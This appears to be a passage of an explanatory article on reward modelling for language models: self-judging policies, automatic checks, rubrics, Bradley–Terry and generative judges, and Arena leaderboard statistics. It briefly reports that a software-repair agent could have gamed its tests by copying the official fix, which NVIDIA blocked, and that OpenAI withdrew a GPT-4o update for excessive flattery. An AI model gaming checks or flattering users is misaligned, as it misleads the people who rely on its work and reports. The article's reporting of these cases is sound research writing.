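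DeepSeek went further and used the policy as its own judge. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaced reward models that output a single number with one network trained both to write responses and to evaluate them against written criteria. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this in 2019 without success. DeepSeek reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but does not say how many it used. An obvious risk is that a model judging its own responses may miss the same errors it made in writing them.

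DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models in this way, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then merges them. The final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token:

loss = Σ wᵢ × (KL divergence of the final model from specialist i)

The KL divergence, which is only a penalty in RLHF, is the entire objective here, and minimizing it pulls the model toward its teachers. NVIDIA used two rounds of the same method for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Any preferences used to train a specialist affect the final model only through that specialist's outputs.

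### Rewards from automatic checks

The last stage of Olmo 3's training shows how heavily developers now rely on automatic checks. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a required format, it returns 1 only if the response meets every constraint. About 80% of the 104,869 prompts for Olmo 3 Think have checks of this kind. The rest are chat prompts, for which a language model scores each response between 0 and 1 without comparing it to another response from the policy.

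These checks don't use any part of the paired-comparison model, because there is no hidden score to infer. Ai2 also removed the KL penalty and saw no instability or over-optimization. A likely reason is that a test suite, unlike a reward model, doesn't lose accuracy when the policy's style changes.

Tests have loopholes, however. When NVIDIA trained a specialist to repair software, the agent could have copied the official fix from the project's later history. NVIDIA deleted that history from the agent's copy of the code and blocked the commands that could have downloaded it again.

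The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at successive stages of training. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares pairs of answers to ordinary requests.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
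| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The checkable skills kept improving, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 9.5 points, erasing the gain from DPO. AlpacaEval scores typically varied by only about 1.2 points between runs, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on checks seems to lose some of what training on preference pairs adds.

### Rewards from written rubrics

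A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10. Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer but experts can say what it should contain.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, a judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score. After 200 training steps, the policy trained with separate checks met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the one trained with the single score. But the answers from separate checks were about twice as long, so the team chose the single score. One possible explanation is that the formula rewards every additional item, whereas a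 judge that gives an overall score stops raising it once further details no longer matter.

According to *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), comparing pairs takes more computation than scoring with a rubric and gives no absolute scale of quality. A rubric gives an absolute score, but it doesn't compare responses directly and depends on how complete its list of criteria is. *RankBuffer* (2026) combined the two by having a language model read seven responses to each prompt, ordered from best to worst, and write three to five weighted criteria. The ranking influenced the reward through these criteria, though nobody fitted a statistical model to it.

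### Bradley–Terry scores against written reasoning

NVIDIA justifies its choice of judge by citing research in which generative reward models generalized better than Bradley–Terry models. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. Results in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that which type does better depends on the benchmark. All three rows in the table use versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

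| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, one score per response | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Wu and colleagues' judge, with written reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| The same judge, answering at once | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |

The judge that reasons in writing is clearly better only on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for resistance to an attractive style. Even there, models that output a single score did better on the easy cases. The difference in accuracy is far smaller than the difference in training data, since the judge learned from 20,000 annotations and Skywork's model from about 20 million. This reduction is much larger than any shown by a method of choosing pairs, although the judge also relies on reasoning skills that Qwen3 already had.

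Written reasoning takes hundreds of tokens per verdict. Wu and colleagues therefore let the judge skip it when its confidence is high, which cut token use by 22.5% and left the average at 84.3. They train the quick answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" as the scores. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the formula never predicts a win with more than 73% probability. It is a convenient loss here, but it no longer describes how often people prefer one response to another.

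Developers still use the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a paper from Meta, treats it as the standard recipe. On held-out pairs, the paper's Bradley–Terry models of various sizes picked the winner 84% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 78% to 84% for models trained with a loss like DPO's.

Halfway through a response, however, the Bradley–Terry models' scores were little better than chance, because training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov added two penalties that pull the score at each token toward the scores at later tokens. This raised accuracy at the halfway point to as much as 88.9% without lowering it at the end. These scores partly indicate which words contributed to the reward.

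### An accurate judge can be a poor teacher

Benchmarks test reward models on fixed pairs, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge stories, some with written reasoning before the verdict and some without, then used each judge to train policies with an online form of DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The system discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

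The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with judges that answered immediately produced better policies. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued.

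A larger language model supplied those ratings, and it had agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so we can't attribute the result to the written reasoning itself. The experiment still shows that benchmark scores are weak evidence about which reward model to train against.

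A judge can also reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, since even a guess between two options is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, for example one that missed a factual error and praised the winner's structure. When they also rewarded judges for making the same main points as human critics, the judges' verdicts became more accurate. This approach requires more from people than a choice between two responses.

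### What the closed developers keep private

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many comparisons their current models learn from, what loss they use or how they choose pairs. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. He knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

His account of buying such data shows that developers still collect comparisons in batches. Vendors deliver them weekly, over about six weeks for a contract of roughly $500,000. The buyer uses the first batches to correct the annotators' instructions and often discards much of that data. The comparisons should cover responses from the current family of models, so they may become outdated if the developer isn't ready to train on them.

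In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It explained that it combines several reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the addition had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-up rates one response on its own, so the new signal was not a comparison. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the signals or how it had trained the main one.

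### Leaderboards fitted by Bradley–Terry

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one of them or for a tie. At first the site updated Elo ratings after each vote. In late 2023 it began fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once, since the order of the votes shouldn't matter if the language models stay the same. It publishes a confidence interval with each rating. In 2024 it added coefficients for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model to account for their effect on votes.

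Arena's team also designed an active rule for choosing pairs, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in 2024. It favors pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. If two pairs are equally closely matched, one with 100 votes gets about 32 times the weight of one with 1,000. In their test, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate every pair's win rate equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores. The Bradley–Terry model already shares information between pairs, so choosing pairs carefully helps less.

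Leaderboards still use far more of the statistics developed for Bradley–Terry models than reward model training does. A leaderboard has at most a few hundred items and thousands of votes for each, so finite scores exist and analysts can check the fit on pairs with many votes. Reward model training data usually has only one judgment per pair. Leaderboard readers also need to know whether a five-point lead is meaningful, because the ranking is the product, whereas a developer can judge a reward model by the policy it produces.

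In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's ratings favored large companies. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Arena replied that every developer may submit as many models as it likes, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use would make no sense.

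When a model is compared with an equally strong opponent whose rating is known, n votes give its rating a standard error of about 347/√n points. For 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points, and the 95% interval is 12 points either way. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the highest rating will on average be about 13 points too high, just outside that interval, which is valid only for a model chosen in advance. Basing the published rating only on votes cast after the release would remove this error.

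Unequal shares of data leave some models with fewer votes and therefore wider intervals around their ratings, but this doesn't systematically disadvantage them if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Otherwise, their ratings also depend on which opponents the site chose. Companies may benefit more from the data themselves, since votes and prompts from Arena show what its visitors like. NVIDIA trained its judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on some of these votes, but without the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses for its rankings.
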